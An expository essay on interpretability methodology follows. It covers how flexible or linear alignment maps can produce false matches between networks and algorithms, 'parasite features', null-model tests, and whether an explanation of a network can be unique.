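Geiger and colleagues use the two algorithms for the puzzle about pairs to show how much depends on this choice. Algorithm 2 stores the first comparison in D₁, which it never uses, and its answer in D₂. We can describe the same computation with two new variables, where B₁ is D₁, and B₂ is 1 if D₁ = D₂ and 0 otherwise. This loses no information, since B₁ and B₂ together determine D₂. In these variables, Algorithm 2 becomes Algorithm 1, because B₂ records whether the last two objects match.

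B₁ and D₁ are the same number, but changing B₁ always changes the answer of Algorithm 2, while changing D₁ never does. This is because the researcher holds B₂ fixed when changing B₁, and D₂ fixed when changing D₁. On the input (0, 1, 0, 0), D₁ and D₂ are both 0, so B₁ is 0 and B₂ is 1. If the researcher sets B₁ to 1 and keeps B₂ at 1, D₁ and D₂ must stay equal, so D₂ also becomes 1 and the answer flips to yes. The intervention has overwritten the answer, even though it seems to act through the unused variable.

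Interventions therefore can't distinguish the two algorithms if we allow this change of variables. Geiger and colleagues add that allowing it would also lead to too many claims about what internal states represent, because that depends partly on their causal role in an algorithm.

### A map for every algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the alignment map can be any invertible function, a network matches every algorithm for its task. The match covers all interventions that insert values from other runs, including runs that contain interventions of their own. The theorem has five assumptions:

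1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has at least one activation vector that makes the remaining layers clearly prefer it.
4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a neuron of its own, in a suitable order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
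5. The network gives the right answer on ordinary inputs.

These are mild conditions for a language model. Nikolaou and colleagues proved the second, injectivity, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues give their own proof for transformers with random weights. The third can fail if a model's final readout makes some tokens impossible to choose, but this seems to be rare in practice.

The proof builds the map one layer at a time. In slightly simplified form, it goes as follows:

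1. List the activation vectors that the layer can produce before anyone intervenes on it. There are countably many of them and uncountably many real numbers, so every vector can have a number of its own as a label.
2. Let the map write a vector's label into each of the new coordinates. Any one coordinate then identifies the run it came from, and therefore the value of every variable in the algorithm.
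3. Assign one coordinate to each variable that belongs in this layer, and leave the rest unused.
4. An interchange intervention now produces a mixture of labels. The mixture shows which runs the researcher combined, so it determines the answer that the algorithm predicts.
5. If no ordinary run produces this mixture, let the inverse of the map send it to an activation vector that gives the predicted answer and has no other use. There are uncountably many such vectors and only countably many mixtures, so the supply never runs out.

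In the puzzle about pairs, suppose the run on (0, 0, 1, 0) has the label 3 and the run on (0, 1, 0, 0) has the label 5. If each run's label fills three coordinates, one for B₁, one for B₂ and one spare, the runs become (3, 3, 3) and (5, 5, 5). Moving B₁ from the second run into the first gives (5, 3, 3). Algorithm 1 predicts "yes" for this mixture, so the map sends it to a vector that makes the network output "yes". For a rival algorithm that predicts "no", another map would send the same mixture to a vector that makes the network output "no".

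The network contributes very little to this success. Its later layers only have to be capable of giving each answer, while the map contains the right response to every possible swap. The map is a lookup table for the algorithm, which is why Sutter, Minder and colleagues describe it as an extreme form of overfitting. Their theorem shows that such a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples or that a learned map would work on new inputs.

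### A perfect score on an untrained model

To see what can be learned, they trained maps of different sizes on Pythia models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. The flexible maps were invertible neural networks. The task, taken from the study of the GPT-2 circuit, was to complete a sentence with whichever of two names occurs only once. The proposed algorithm records in a single inner variable whether the first or the second name is repeated, then outputs the other name.

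With flexible maps, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) reached 100% on models of every size with random weights. These models can't do the task, so the theorem's fifth assumption doesn't hold for them. The swaps could still succeed because different sentences produce different activations, and a flexible map can turn that difference into whatever output the algorithm predicts.

The results for the largest model are more informative because Sutter, Minder and colleagues repeated the search at several stages of its training. The model began to master the task at around step 3,000. A map with eight layers scored nearly 100% at every stage, even before training. A four-layer map did almost as well, except for a dip at step 1,000. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only as training advanced, and a linear map came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model, roughly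 tracking the model's own accuracy.

So a perfect score alone doesn't show whether the model has learned the task, but the simplest map that achieves one depends on training. Sutter, Minder and colleagues were inclined to see the linear map's results as support for the model encoding the variable linearly, but said they could not justify this formally. The linear map's score was also sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even this map may have learned part of the task.

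A second set of experiments used a small network with three hidden layers, trained on the puzzle about pairs. Where the two comparisons B₁ and B₂ appeared to be located depended on the map. With linear maps, their IIA dropped considerably in the third layer, which could suggest that the network had merged them by then. With flexible maps, IIA was nearly perfect in all three layers. Even on a network with random weights, the most flexible map scored over 80%.

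For one algorithm, IIA stayed at about 50% with every map. This algorithm copies the first object into a variable and computes the answer from it in a single step. Sutter, Minder and colleagues attribute the result to the limited capacity of their maps, since the object's identity did seem to be present in the activations. So in practice researchers can't yet match every network to every algorithm, but a good score from a flexible map is still poor evidence that the network uses the algorithm.

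### How a linear map can join unrelated directions

Most researchers allow only linear maps, which rules out the lookup table. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *Parasite Features* that linear maps can also produce a false match.

They begin with a thought experiment about a language model that handles English verbs correctly. They add one neuron to a middle layer, whose activation is −1 if the subject of the sentence is masculine and +1 if it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing weights, so the new model behaves exactly like the old one. They then consider the absurd hypothesis that the model uses a singular verb after masculine subjects and a plural verb after feminine ones, as in "The woman next to the counter are".

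A linear map can appear to confirm this, as in this invented example. Let g be the gender neuron and n an activation that controls the verb. The model writes "is" when n is below 0 and "are" when n is above 0. All the test sentences have singular subjects, and n is −0.5 in each. The map replaces g and n with u₁ = g and u₂ = n − g. The researcher then copies the value of u₁ from the sentence about a woman into the sentence about a man.

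| Run | g | n | u₁ | u₂ | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: "The man next to the counter" | −1 | −0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | is |
| Source: "The woman next to the counter" | 1 | −0.5 | 1 | −1.5 | is |
| Base with u₁ from the source | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | are |

The coordinate u₁ is the gender neuron, g. Because u₂ must stay at 0.5, raising g by 2 also raises n by 2. Gender therefore appears to change the verb, but the effect comes entirely from what the researcher holds fixed, as with the unused variable in Algorithm 2.

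Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. It joins a discriminative direction, along which the activations separate two classes of input, to a steering direction, which changes the output in a predictable way. In a normal run, the model doesn't use one to set the other. For any invertible linear map, moving the first new coordinate from a source to a base gives

h_new = h_base + (r·(h_source − h_base))·w

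where r is the direction the map reads from and w is the direction it writes to. The only constraint is that r·w = 1. In the example, r is (1, 0) and w is (1, 1), so the map reads gender and writes to both gender and number.

### When a parasite exists

The theorem in *Parasite Features* requires a discriminative direction and a steering direction that don't lie along the same line, and enough separation between the two classes:

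ε_gap / ε_spread > (ε_max + δ_steer) / (2·δ_disc)

Along the discriminative direction, every input is more than δ_disc from zero, with the two classes on opposite sides, and ε_spread is the largest difference between inputs of the same class. Along the steering direction, the output is reliably of one kind above δ_steer and of the other kind below −δ_steer. Along this same direction, ε_max is the largest distance of any input from zero, and ε_gap is the smallest distance from any input to either threshold.

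Suppose the two directions are at right angles and the map multiplies the difference along the first by a factor λ before adding it to the second. The inequality holds exactly when some λ meets two conditions. When the source and base belong to different classes, the shift must carry the activations past the threshold, which it does if 2·δ_disc·λ is greater than ε_max + δ_steer. When they belong to the same class, the shift must leave the output unchanged, which it does if ε_spread·λ is less than ε_gap.

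Suppose that, in the example, the gender neuron varies between 0.9 and 1.1 in size, and the verb is reliable once n is more than 0.1 from zero. Then λ must be greater than 0.6/1.8 (about 0.33) and less than 0.4/0.2 (2). The map in the table has a λ of 1. If the neuron's signal were ten times weaker, a λ of 10 would have the same effect.

Rotations are safer because they can't amplify a signal. A rotation reads from and writes to the same direction, so to link gender with number it has to use a direction between the two. At 45 degrees, it adds half of the difference in g to n. With g at −1 and +1, that moves n from −0.5 to 0.5, and the verb still changes to "are". If the difference in g were ten times smaller, n would only reach −0.4 and the verb would stay "is". Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove a second theorem for rotations, with stricter conditions. One is that δ_disc must be greater than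 ε_max + δ_steer, so the two classes must already be far apart.

Checking the model's ordinary behaviour would rule out the gender hypothesis. The model outputs "is" after "The woman next to the counter", whereas the hypothetical algorithm outputs "are". A parasite is a danger only when the algorithm also gives the right answers without intervention.

### The carry digit in two-digit addition

People who add 27 and 64 on paper get 11 from the ones digits, write down 1 and carry 1 to the tens, which gives 91. One hypothesis, from an established interpretability benchmark, is that a language model might do the same, with an inner variable that records whether there is a carry. To test this, a researcher can take the variable's value from a run on 18 + 11, where there is no carry, and insert it into the run on 27 + 64. If the model uses the variable, its answer should change from 91 to 81.

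Llama-3.1-8B gets over 99% of such sums right, but earlier attempts to find the carry with rotations had failed. Sutter, Yao and colleagues used an only slightly more flexible map. It rotates the whole activation vector, applies an invertible linear map to two of the resulting coordinates, and swaps the first of the two. They trained it on 34,400 pairs of sums and tested it on 1,000 new items. It worked best at layer 20, where the swaps reliably changed the tens digit as predicted.

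The same method that appeared to find a carry variable succeeded just as well with hypotheses that make no sense. Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained maps that used the presence or absence of a carry to change the answer by 1, by 2, and so on up to 9. A change of 3, for instance, would turn 91 into 88. No sensible method of addition has such a step, yet every map succeeded at least 96.6% of the time. Success with a change of 10 is therefore very weak evidence that the model carries. Like random tags for probes, these maps measure how well alignment search performs when there is nothing to find.

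They also removed the two-dimensional plane that the map had found.

| Removed at layer 20 | Accuracy on two-digit sums |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.1% |
| The plane found by the map | 98.8% |
| A random plane (ten trials) | 99.12% (± 0.13) |

If the model relied on this plane to carry, accuracy should have dropped sharply, because many two-digit sums need a carry. It dropped by 0.3 percentage points, slightly more than random planes caused, so the plane may play a small part. This small drop is strong evidence against the carry interpretation, but it isn't conclusive because, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues warn, language models can compensate for missing components. It also doesn't show that Llama has no carry variable, since the model might store one nonlinearly.

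Another possibility is that Llama handles these sums with the addition algorithm that Feucht and colleagues found in the same model. If so, it may not need a separate carry, and the total would already be present by layer 20, where a steering direction could raise or lower it.

### Where ordinary inputs lie

Sutter, Yao and colleagues found their most direct evidence for parasites in the geometry of the plane. They moved randomly chosen prompts to points all over the plane and recorded how the output changed at each one.

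If a model uses a variable, ordinary inputs should already lie in the region that produces the matching output. This held for the real rule of number agreement in Pythia-1B. Sentences with singular subjects lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and those with plural subjects lay in the region that produces plural verbs. The same direction could therefore both separate the inputs and steer the output.

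The planes for gender and for the carry looked different. The two classes of input were clearly separated along one diagonal, but both lay in a region where the output didn't change. The output changed along the other diagonal, at right angles to the first. Similarly, in the invented example, sentences about a man and sentences about a woman both have n = −0.5, on the "is" side. The swap gives "are" because it moves the sentence about a man to n = 1.5, where no sentence with a singular subject lies. A sentence about "the women" might lie there, so the swap doesn't necessarily put the network in an abnormal state.

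A simple additional test is to move both coordinates of the plane at once. In the gender example, this would copy n as well as g from the source. Since n is −0.5 in both sentences, the verb would stay "is". If the model used the variable, the larger swap should still change the output.

The geometric check is harder to apply to a map that uses dozens of dimensions, which can't be plotted as easily as a plane. A right angle between two directions also suggests, but does not prove, that they are unrelated. Sutter, Yao and colleagues leave the idea of causally independent directions partly informal, and accept that a model might keep two directions separate even though they overlap or concern related properties.

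### The earlier dispute over patching

Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues had described a similar problem in 2024 for interventions on subspaces, often called patching. In their "interpretability illusions", one direction separates the inputs but has no effect on the output, like the inert neuron. A second, dormant direction can change the output but doesn't vary across ordinary inputs. Swapping activations along a line between the two activates the dormant direction. Makelov and colleagues considered the resulting explanation unfaithful because it relies on a direction that has no effect on the rest of the network.

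Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation may also lie partly along directions that later layers ignore. Suppose an early layer signals a plural subject by raising two activations together, and the next layer reads only the first of them. A swap along the diagonal changes both, so it makes use of an ignored direction, but the subject's number really does determine the verb. (Atticus Geiger is an author of both papers.)

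The reply shows that an ignored direction isn't enough to make an explanation false. Swapping only the part that later layers read could distinguish the two cases. In the example with the plural subject, that part differs between the source and the base, so the verb would still change. In an illusion, that part has the same value in both, so the output wouldn't change.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues regard these illusions as a special case of parasite features. A model may use a parasite's discriminative direction for something else, just as real models need to track a subject's gender to choose between "he" and "she". The parasite's steering direction may also be active in ordinary runs. Checking for ignored or dormant directions would therefore miss many parasites. The researchers suspect that other methods are vulnerable too, since a probe's direction might steer an unrelated output, and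 a sparse autoencoder might merge two unrelated directions into one feature.

### Which maps to admit

One response is to allow only maps that fit a hypothesis about how the network encodes information. Sutter, Minder and colleagues suggest using linear maps for features when there is reason to think those features are linear. But the conclusion then depends on the hypothesis, and a search limited to linear maps can't test whether the encoding is linear.

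Restricting the maps further, to rotations, would have avoided the false carry, but it doesn't reliably exclude parasites. When Sutter, Yao and colleagues looked for the gender rule in Qwen2-1.5B, the best rotation shifted the odds towards the intended verb by a factor of about 8, and the more flexible map by about 17. In GPT-2 Medium, both kinds of map shifted the odds by a factor of about 12. One explanation they offer is that the rotations also found parasites in this model.

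Another response is to penalize a map for its complexity, as description length does for probes. This works well against the unrestricted theorem, because a map that specifies the response to every swap is about as long as a table of the responses and so compresses nothing. It also makes good use of the training results, in which the simplest successful map became simpler as the model learned the task. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues point out that researchers never agreed on how to trade accuracy against complexity for probes, and they see no principled way to do it for maps. Parasites also have short descriptions. The map in the gender example needs only two directions and one factor, so any penalty high enough to exclude it would exclude many genuine findings too.

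Geiger and colleagues argue that questions about implementation and representation are best explored in connection with generalisation and prediction. Sutter, Minder and colleagues' experiments with names partly support this. When they trained a flexible map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, IIA was low. The maps with perfect scores had also been tested on new sentences, but they evidently passed only because the names were familiar. A test of generalisation therefore has to change whatever the map could have memorised.

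An algorithm that comes from the trained map rather than the model can pass even this stricter test. Sutter, Yao and colleagues gave Llama short reviews such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding", and trained a map to make the subject control the sentiment, so that entertainment counted as positive and food as negative. The test sentences used nouns and adjectives that had not occurred in training. Swaps between the two kinds of subject still raised the probability of the intended verdict relative to the other by a factor of 37, on average. The map worked on new words because the model itself has general directions for both subject and sentiment, but the connection between them came from the map.

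A parasite can less easily reproduce the other effects that the proposed variable should have. For example, an unrelated steering direction would be very unlikely to change Othello-GPT's predicted moves correctly in every position. The swaps in Llama also worked in ordinary sums, and there is no particular reason to expect that of a parasite fitted to month questions.

Researchers could run this kind of test on the supposed carry by shifting the activations along its steering direction while the model is only repeating the number 91. If the model then outputs 81, the direction lowers whatever number the model is about to output, whether or not any addition took place.

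## Must there be one right explanation?

A better test can expose a false account of how Llama adds, but more than one account may still pass it. Realists about explanation hold that a network runs a particular algorithm and that research should find it. Pragmatists regard an explanation as a fitted summary of the network and judge it by how well it answers the questions someone has. If two conflicting accounts pass every test so far, a realist has to say the work is unfinished, while a pragmatist can use whichever serves the purpose better.

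### One network, one algorithm

A trained network's weights are fixed, and it does the same arithmetic every time it receives the same input, so questions about its steps seem to have answers. By layer 18, Llama either has or hasn't turned "thirteen months after August" into a month, regardless of what anyone wants to know about it. A realist can argue that most rival explanations coexist only because nobody has yet run the experiment that would decide between them. For example, the circle account and the addition account fitted Llama's correct answers equally well, and Feucht and colleagues distinguished them by moving Llama's activations into addition prompts.

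Ayonrinde and Jaburi take this side. They require explanations to refer to real entities in the network, and they regard virtues such as simplicity as reliable signs of truth, not just conveniences for the reader.

Realism also offers a reason why some explanations keep working in new situations. An account of the steps a network really takes should hold wherever the network takes those steps. A summary fitted to one range of inputs may not hold outside that range, which matters to anyone worried that a model behaves well in tests and badly elsewhere.

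A realist doesn't have to insist on a single description. We can describe Llama's arithmetic neuron by neuron or as an addition followed by a conversion, and both descriptions can be true. But a realist can't accept that two accounts are both right if they contradict each other about the same steps.

### Explanations as useful summaries

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025, later revised), a position paper, argues that no single explanation of a neural network is the correct one. A researcher who wants to predict a model's answers to new questions needs a different summary from one who wants to control the model by changing its activations. But once the researcher has chosen a purpose, some summaries serve it objectively better than others.

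Pragmatism has also changed what some researchers work on. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. It now picks problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well, and measures progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for the real goal. The team recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and designing new ones only when those fail. It still allows curiosity-driven projects, but with a time limit and a proxy task at the end to check the result. The finding that activation oracles failed to beat a linear probe, even with extra training on narrow tasks, supports starting with simple methods.

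A realist could believe that a network runs a particular algorithm and still accept the policy, because they think finding the algorithm would take too long. The objections to the policy are also partly about research strategy. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that nobody can say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict the uses of their theories before they had them.

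Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, raise an objection I find harder to answer. They argue that success on a proxy task is evidence about the real goal only if it rules out internal explanations that would solve the proxy but fail at the goal. They cite probes built on sparse autoencoder features. These probes did worse when the kind of input changed, which they attribute to training data that had not determined which features should carry over. So even someone who cares only about results has to know which rival explanations the evidence excludes.

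Both sides therefore need to know whether an explanation is identifiable, meaning that the available evidence rules out every admissible rival. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes identifiability as a precondition for realist claims, because a true algorithm doesn't help researchers who can't distinguish it from false ones.

### Counting every explanation of a small network

In a large model, nobody can list all the possible explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, therefore trained networks small enough for an exhaustive search. The networks learned logical functions of a few bits. Méloux and colleagues then applied the two usual strategies, but kept every explanation that passed instead of stopping at a good one:

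1. Starting from the network, they looked for every circuit that reproduces its output perfectly, then for every way of reading the circuit's units as logic gates.
2. Starting from candidate algorithms, they looked for every way of matching an algorithm's variables to groups of units that gives an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%.

One of the networks had learned XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. It contained 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 in all. The other strategy produced 159 perfect matches, even though Méloux and colleagues used only two candidate algorithms and kept only minimal matches, which involve no more of the network than they need.

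Explanations of a function as simple as XOR can differ in substance. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs aren't both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. On the input (1, 1), the first method's checks give 1 and 0, while the second method's both give 0.

Some of the 85 circuits probably differ only trivially, because adding a unit with no effect leaves a perfect circuit perfect. The minimal matches are therefore stronger evidence, and fewer than 2% of the networks in the wider study had exactly one. As network size increased, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to about 910,000 by one count and from 8 to about 3,700 by another. Preferring sparse explanations did not single one out either.

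A later study, *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, also used small networks and logical tasks to look for the conditions that produce so many equivalent circuits. Widening the hidden layers significantly increased the number of circuits, while training methods that encourage sparsity were only weakly correlated with uniqueness. Task complexity was a strong predictor.

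It is unusually easy to find many explanations that fit these tasks. XOR has four inputs, so an explanation has to get only four cases right, plus the interventions that combine them. A language model's behaviour on millions of sentences rules out far more explanations. But a language model also has far more parts to which a false explanation could be fitted, and nobody has shown which effect is larger.

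Méloux and colleagues consider the pragmatic response that several explanations are acceptable as long as each one predicts well and helps control the network. They compare this to mechanics, which has both a Lagrangian and a Hamiltonian formulation. The comparison seems to fit only some of the rival explanations. Physicists can translate one formulation into the other and always get the same prediction. The two methods for XOR also agree on every input, but they lead to different predictions about what would happen if someone changed an intermediate result.

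### A dead salmon and a random network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity predicted the emotional situations. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to pass by chance.

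*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the dead salmon experiment on a BERT network with random weights. It runs 300 sentences from film reviews through the network, averages the activations over each sentence, and looks for correlations between the main directions of variation in each layer and whether the review was positive. Several were nominally significant, meaning that chance alone would produce a correlation that strong less than 5% of the time. But at that threshold, one test in 20 should succeed when there is nothing to find. A probe on the same activations also predicted the sentiment better than guessing.

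A correction for multiple tests would remove the correlations, so the paper treats this as the easy case. It distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail:

| Failure | What goes wrong | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on chance, on the sample or on settings such as the random seed | The correlations in the random BERT |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly | Looking for a rotation when a network stores position in a vector's size |
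| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | The 159 minimal matches for XOR |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The researcher measures one thing and reports another | Reporting that a network computes tense because a probe can decode it |

To guard against dead salmons, a researcher can compare the trained network with null models. The paper sets out a test for this:

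1. Apply the method to the trained network and record a score, such as a probe's accuracy.
2. Make B copies of the network with new random weights, and apply exactly the same method to each.
3. Count the copies that score at least as high as the trained network.
4. Calculate p = (1 + count)/(B + 1).

The 1 in the formula stands for the trained network itself. If training had made no difference to the score, the trained network would be as likely to come first as any of the random ones. With 20 random networks, there are 21 scores, so the chance of coming first is 1/21, or about 0.048. This is the smallest p-value that 20 random networks can give, and it is just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If a single random network did as well as the trained one, p would be 2/21, or about 0.095, and the result would no longer count as significant. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value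 is 1/101, and p stays below 0.05 even if four of them match the trained network.

The test covered three kinds of probe, each compared with 100 random networks. For sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. The third kind of probe used a small Pythia model to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The random networks in this comparison kept the trained word vectors, from which a probe could already account for about 45% of the variation in location. Passing the vectors through random layers reduced this to 38% by the last layer, while passing them through the trained layers increased it slightly. The trained model was clearly ahead in the final layers.

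The sentiment test measures how much BERT's trained layers add to what random layers already preserve. Random layers keep much of the information about which words occurred, and a word such as "dreadful" indicates a review's verdict, so the result doesn't show that BERT ignores sentiment. Other null models can be used to test other things. Giving new weights to only one block tests whether that block matters, and comparison with a partly trained network can show when in training a result appears.

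Passing the test says nothing about uniqueness, however. Two contradictory accounts of a trained network could both beat every random one.

### Fixing the question first

To say when an explanation is unique, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* first defines an explanatory task. It has three parts:

- **Queries.** These are the questions that the explanation has to answer, such as "What would the output be if this activation were 0?" A distribution, μ, says how much each query counts.
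- **Admissible explanations.** This is the set ℰ of permitted forms, for instance all linear probes or all circuits made of attention heads.
- **An error measure.** This is a function D that compares the explanation's answer with what the network does.

The error of an explanation e is its average error over the queries:

L(e) = E over q∼μ of D(q(network), Sₑ(q))

Here q(network) is the true answer to the query and Sₑ(q) is the answer e gives. The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation in ℰ has the lowest L, ignoring differences the researcher declared unimportant beforehand, such as a rotation of the coordinates.

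Scores from probing and interchange interventions both fit this scheme. In probing, the queries concern only the network's ordinary runs, and ℰ may contain all linear maps. Interchange intervention accuracy is 1 − L when the queries are equally weighted interchange interventions and D is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one. Because tasks differ in these choices, a network can have a unique explanation relative to one task and thousands relative to another.

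This lets the pragmatist choose the question freely and still gives the realist an objective answer to it. It also lets a researcher cheat by considering only a short list of explanations on which the favoured one is bound to win. The paper doesn't forbid this, but it asks researchers to report which explanations they allowed, so that readers can see the restriction was an assumption, not a finding.

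### Too little evidence, or too many mechanisms

Several explanations can have the same error for two different reasons. One is *underspecification*, where there is too little evidence to choose between them. For example, two probes might read different directions and predict the labels equally well because the directions always varied together in the training sentences. This is mainly a problem for methods that only predict, such as probes and sparse autoencoders. The paper's remedy is to narrow the set of admissible explanations, for instance by limiting a probe's size.

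In *overdetermination*, the network itself contains several mechanisms, each sufficient for the behaviour. This mainly affects methods that intervene on the network, and the remedy is to test the network further, usually with more targeted interventions.

In the paper's example of overdetermination, the only input, X, is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. A circuit is the set of units a researcher keeps, with the others set to 0.

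| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, with A changed to 1 | X = 0, with B changed to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Empty circuit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three circuits fit perfectly on ordinary inputs. A preference for small circuits leaves two of them, one using only A and the other only B. A and B are interchangeable, so there is no neutral way to choose between these two. The preference for small circuits also rules out the third circuit, which is the only one that correctly predicts the effects of interventions. Changing A and B separately is enough to identify it.

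A researcher who treats overdetermination as underspecification will wrongly report one pathway as the mechanism, and may then be surprised when removing it changes nothing.

If some admissible explanation is perfect, adding queries can reduce the number of perfect explanations but never increase it. Joshi and colleagues illustrate the value of a new kind of query with two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at the filings or weighing them reveals no difference, but a magnet does. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which intervention will reveal such a difference. Wang and colleagues found the backup heads in GPT-2 only because they had ablated the heads that these back up.

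### What the surviving accounts have in common

Joshi and colleagues point out that showing a circuit exists does not show that it is the only one. If changing a set of components changes the behaviour, those components give some control over it. Calling them *the* mechanism also implies that no other set would give that control, which the experiment did not test. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they found that readers could interpret roughly half the claims as stronger than the methods supported. They blame the field's unsettled vocabulary and do not conclude that the findings are unreliable.

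They understand identifiability in terms of what stays the same across all the explanations that fit the evidence equally well. A realist could therefore reply that the right explanation may be whatever these explanations share, rather than any one of them.

In the example with two copies of X, the reply fails if the evidence comes only from ordinary inputs. The circuit with only A and the circuit with only B have no units in common. They agree only that the input reaches the output through A or B, and since the network has no other route, this adds nothing to a description of its behaviour. Once the interventions have ruled out both circuits, the remaining account makes the definite claim that either copy is enough without the other.

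The reply does better in experiments by Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To estimate this for a pair of networks without first interpreting them, they do the following:

1. Make variants of each network by altering components that play no part in the behaviour.
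2. Check whether the first network's activations resemble those of its own variant at least as closely as they resemble the second network's. "Resemble" means that a linear map can turn one set of activations into the other with little error.
3. Do the same starting from the second network, and repeat with new variants.
4. Add up the "yes" answers, divide by the number of rounds to get r, and calculate the congruity, 1 − |r − 1|.

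If the networks share an interpretation, a network's own variant should be no closer than the other network, so each check comes out "yes" about half the time. Then r and the congruity are both 1. If a network's own variant is always closer, r is 2 and the congruity is 0.

Sun and Toneva tested this on networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for the task. Four sort the list and check the result, and the other two detect duplicates by counting. They built 100 networks for each algorithm, all more than 96% accurate. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms, but only 0.01 between a sorting algorithm and a counting one.

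All 600 networks behave almost identically, so the sorting networks must share more than their behaviour. This is good evidence that different accounts can have something in common beyond a restatement of that behaviour.

The method also gave sensible results when models had to complete a sentence with the right one of two names. Earlier studies had found one circuit for this task in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models of all sizes. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, although two Pythia models were unexpectedly close to a GPT-2 model. However, Sun and Toneva made the variants by altering components outside the circuits those studies had found. If other circuits would also pass, the variants might not cover everything that shares the interpretation.

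How much two accounts share also depends on the level of detail, as Sun and Toneva show with two extremes. At one extreme, the interpretation of a circuit is the circuit itself, and only that circuit implements it. At the other, the interpretation is the single step "compute the answer", and every network with the right outputs implements it. A coarser interpretation covers more networks but gives less information about each. All the surviving accounts share something if they are described coarsely enough, but at the coarsest level they share only the behaviour they explain.

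How detailed an explanation must be depends on its use. Joshi and colleagues suggest that classifying inputs into two groups requires only a representation that is correct up to a linear change of coordinates, and that steering a model requires the right subspace for a concept. Editing a particular piece of knowledge requires the individual elements. Two accounts that agree about the subspace but disagree about the elements are therefore equally good for steering, and a pragmatist has no reason to choose between them.

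An explanation can have rivals and still be more than a restatement. The account of the toy network that mentions only A implies that changing B would have no effect. This is false, but a restatement would not have implied anything about changing B. When several accounts fit the evidence, the evidence supports only the part they all share. If they share only the behaviour, as the circuits for A and B did before the interventions, the evidence supports no more than a restatement, however detailed each account is.

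By this standard, the evidence about Llama's calendar arithmetic supports a substantial conclusion. The swaps into addition prompts tended to give different sums for thirteen months and for one month. Another account of how the model finds the month thirteen months after August may still be possible, but it would have to include a stage at which the model still distinguishes thirteen months from one.
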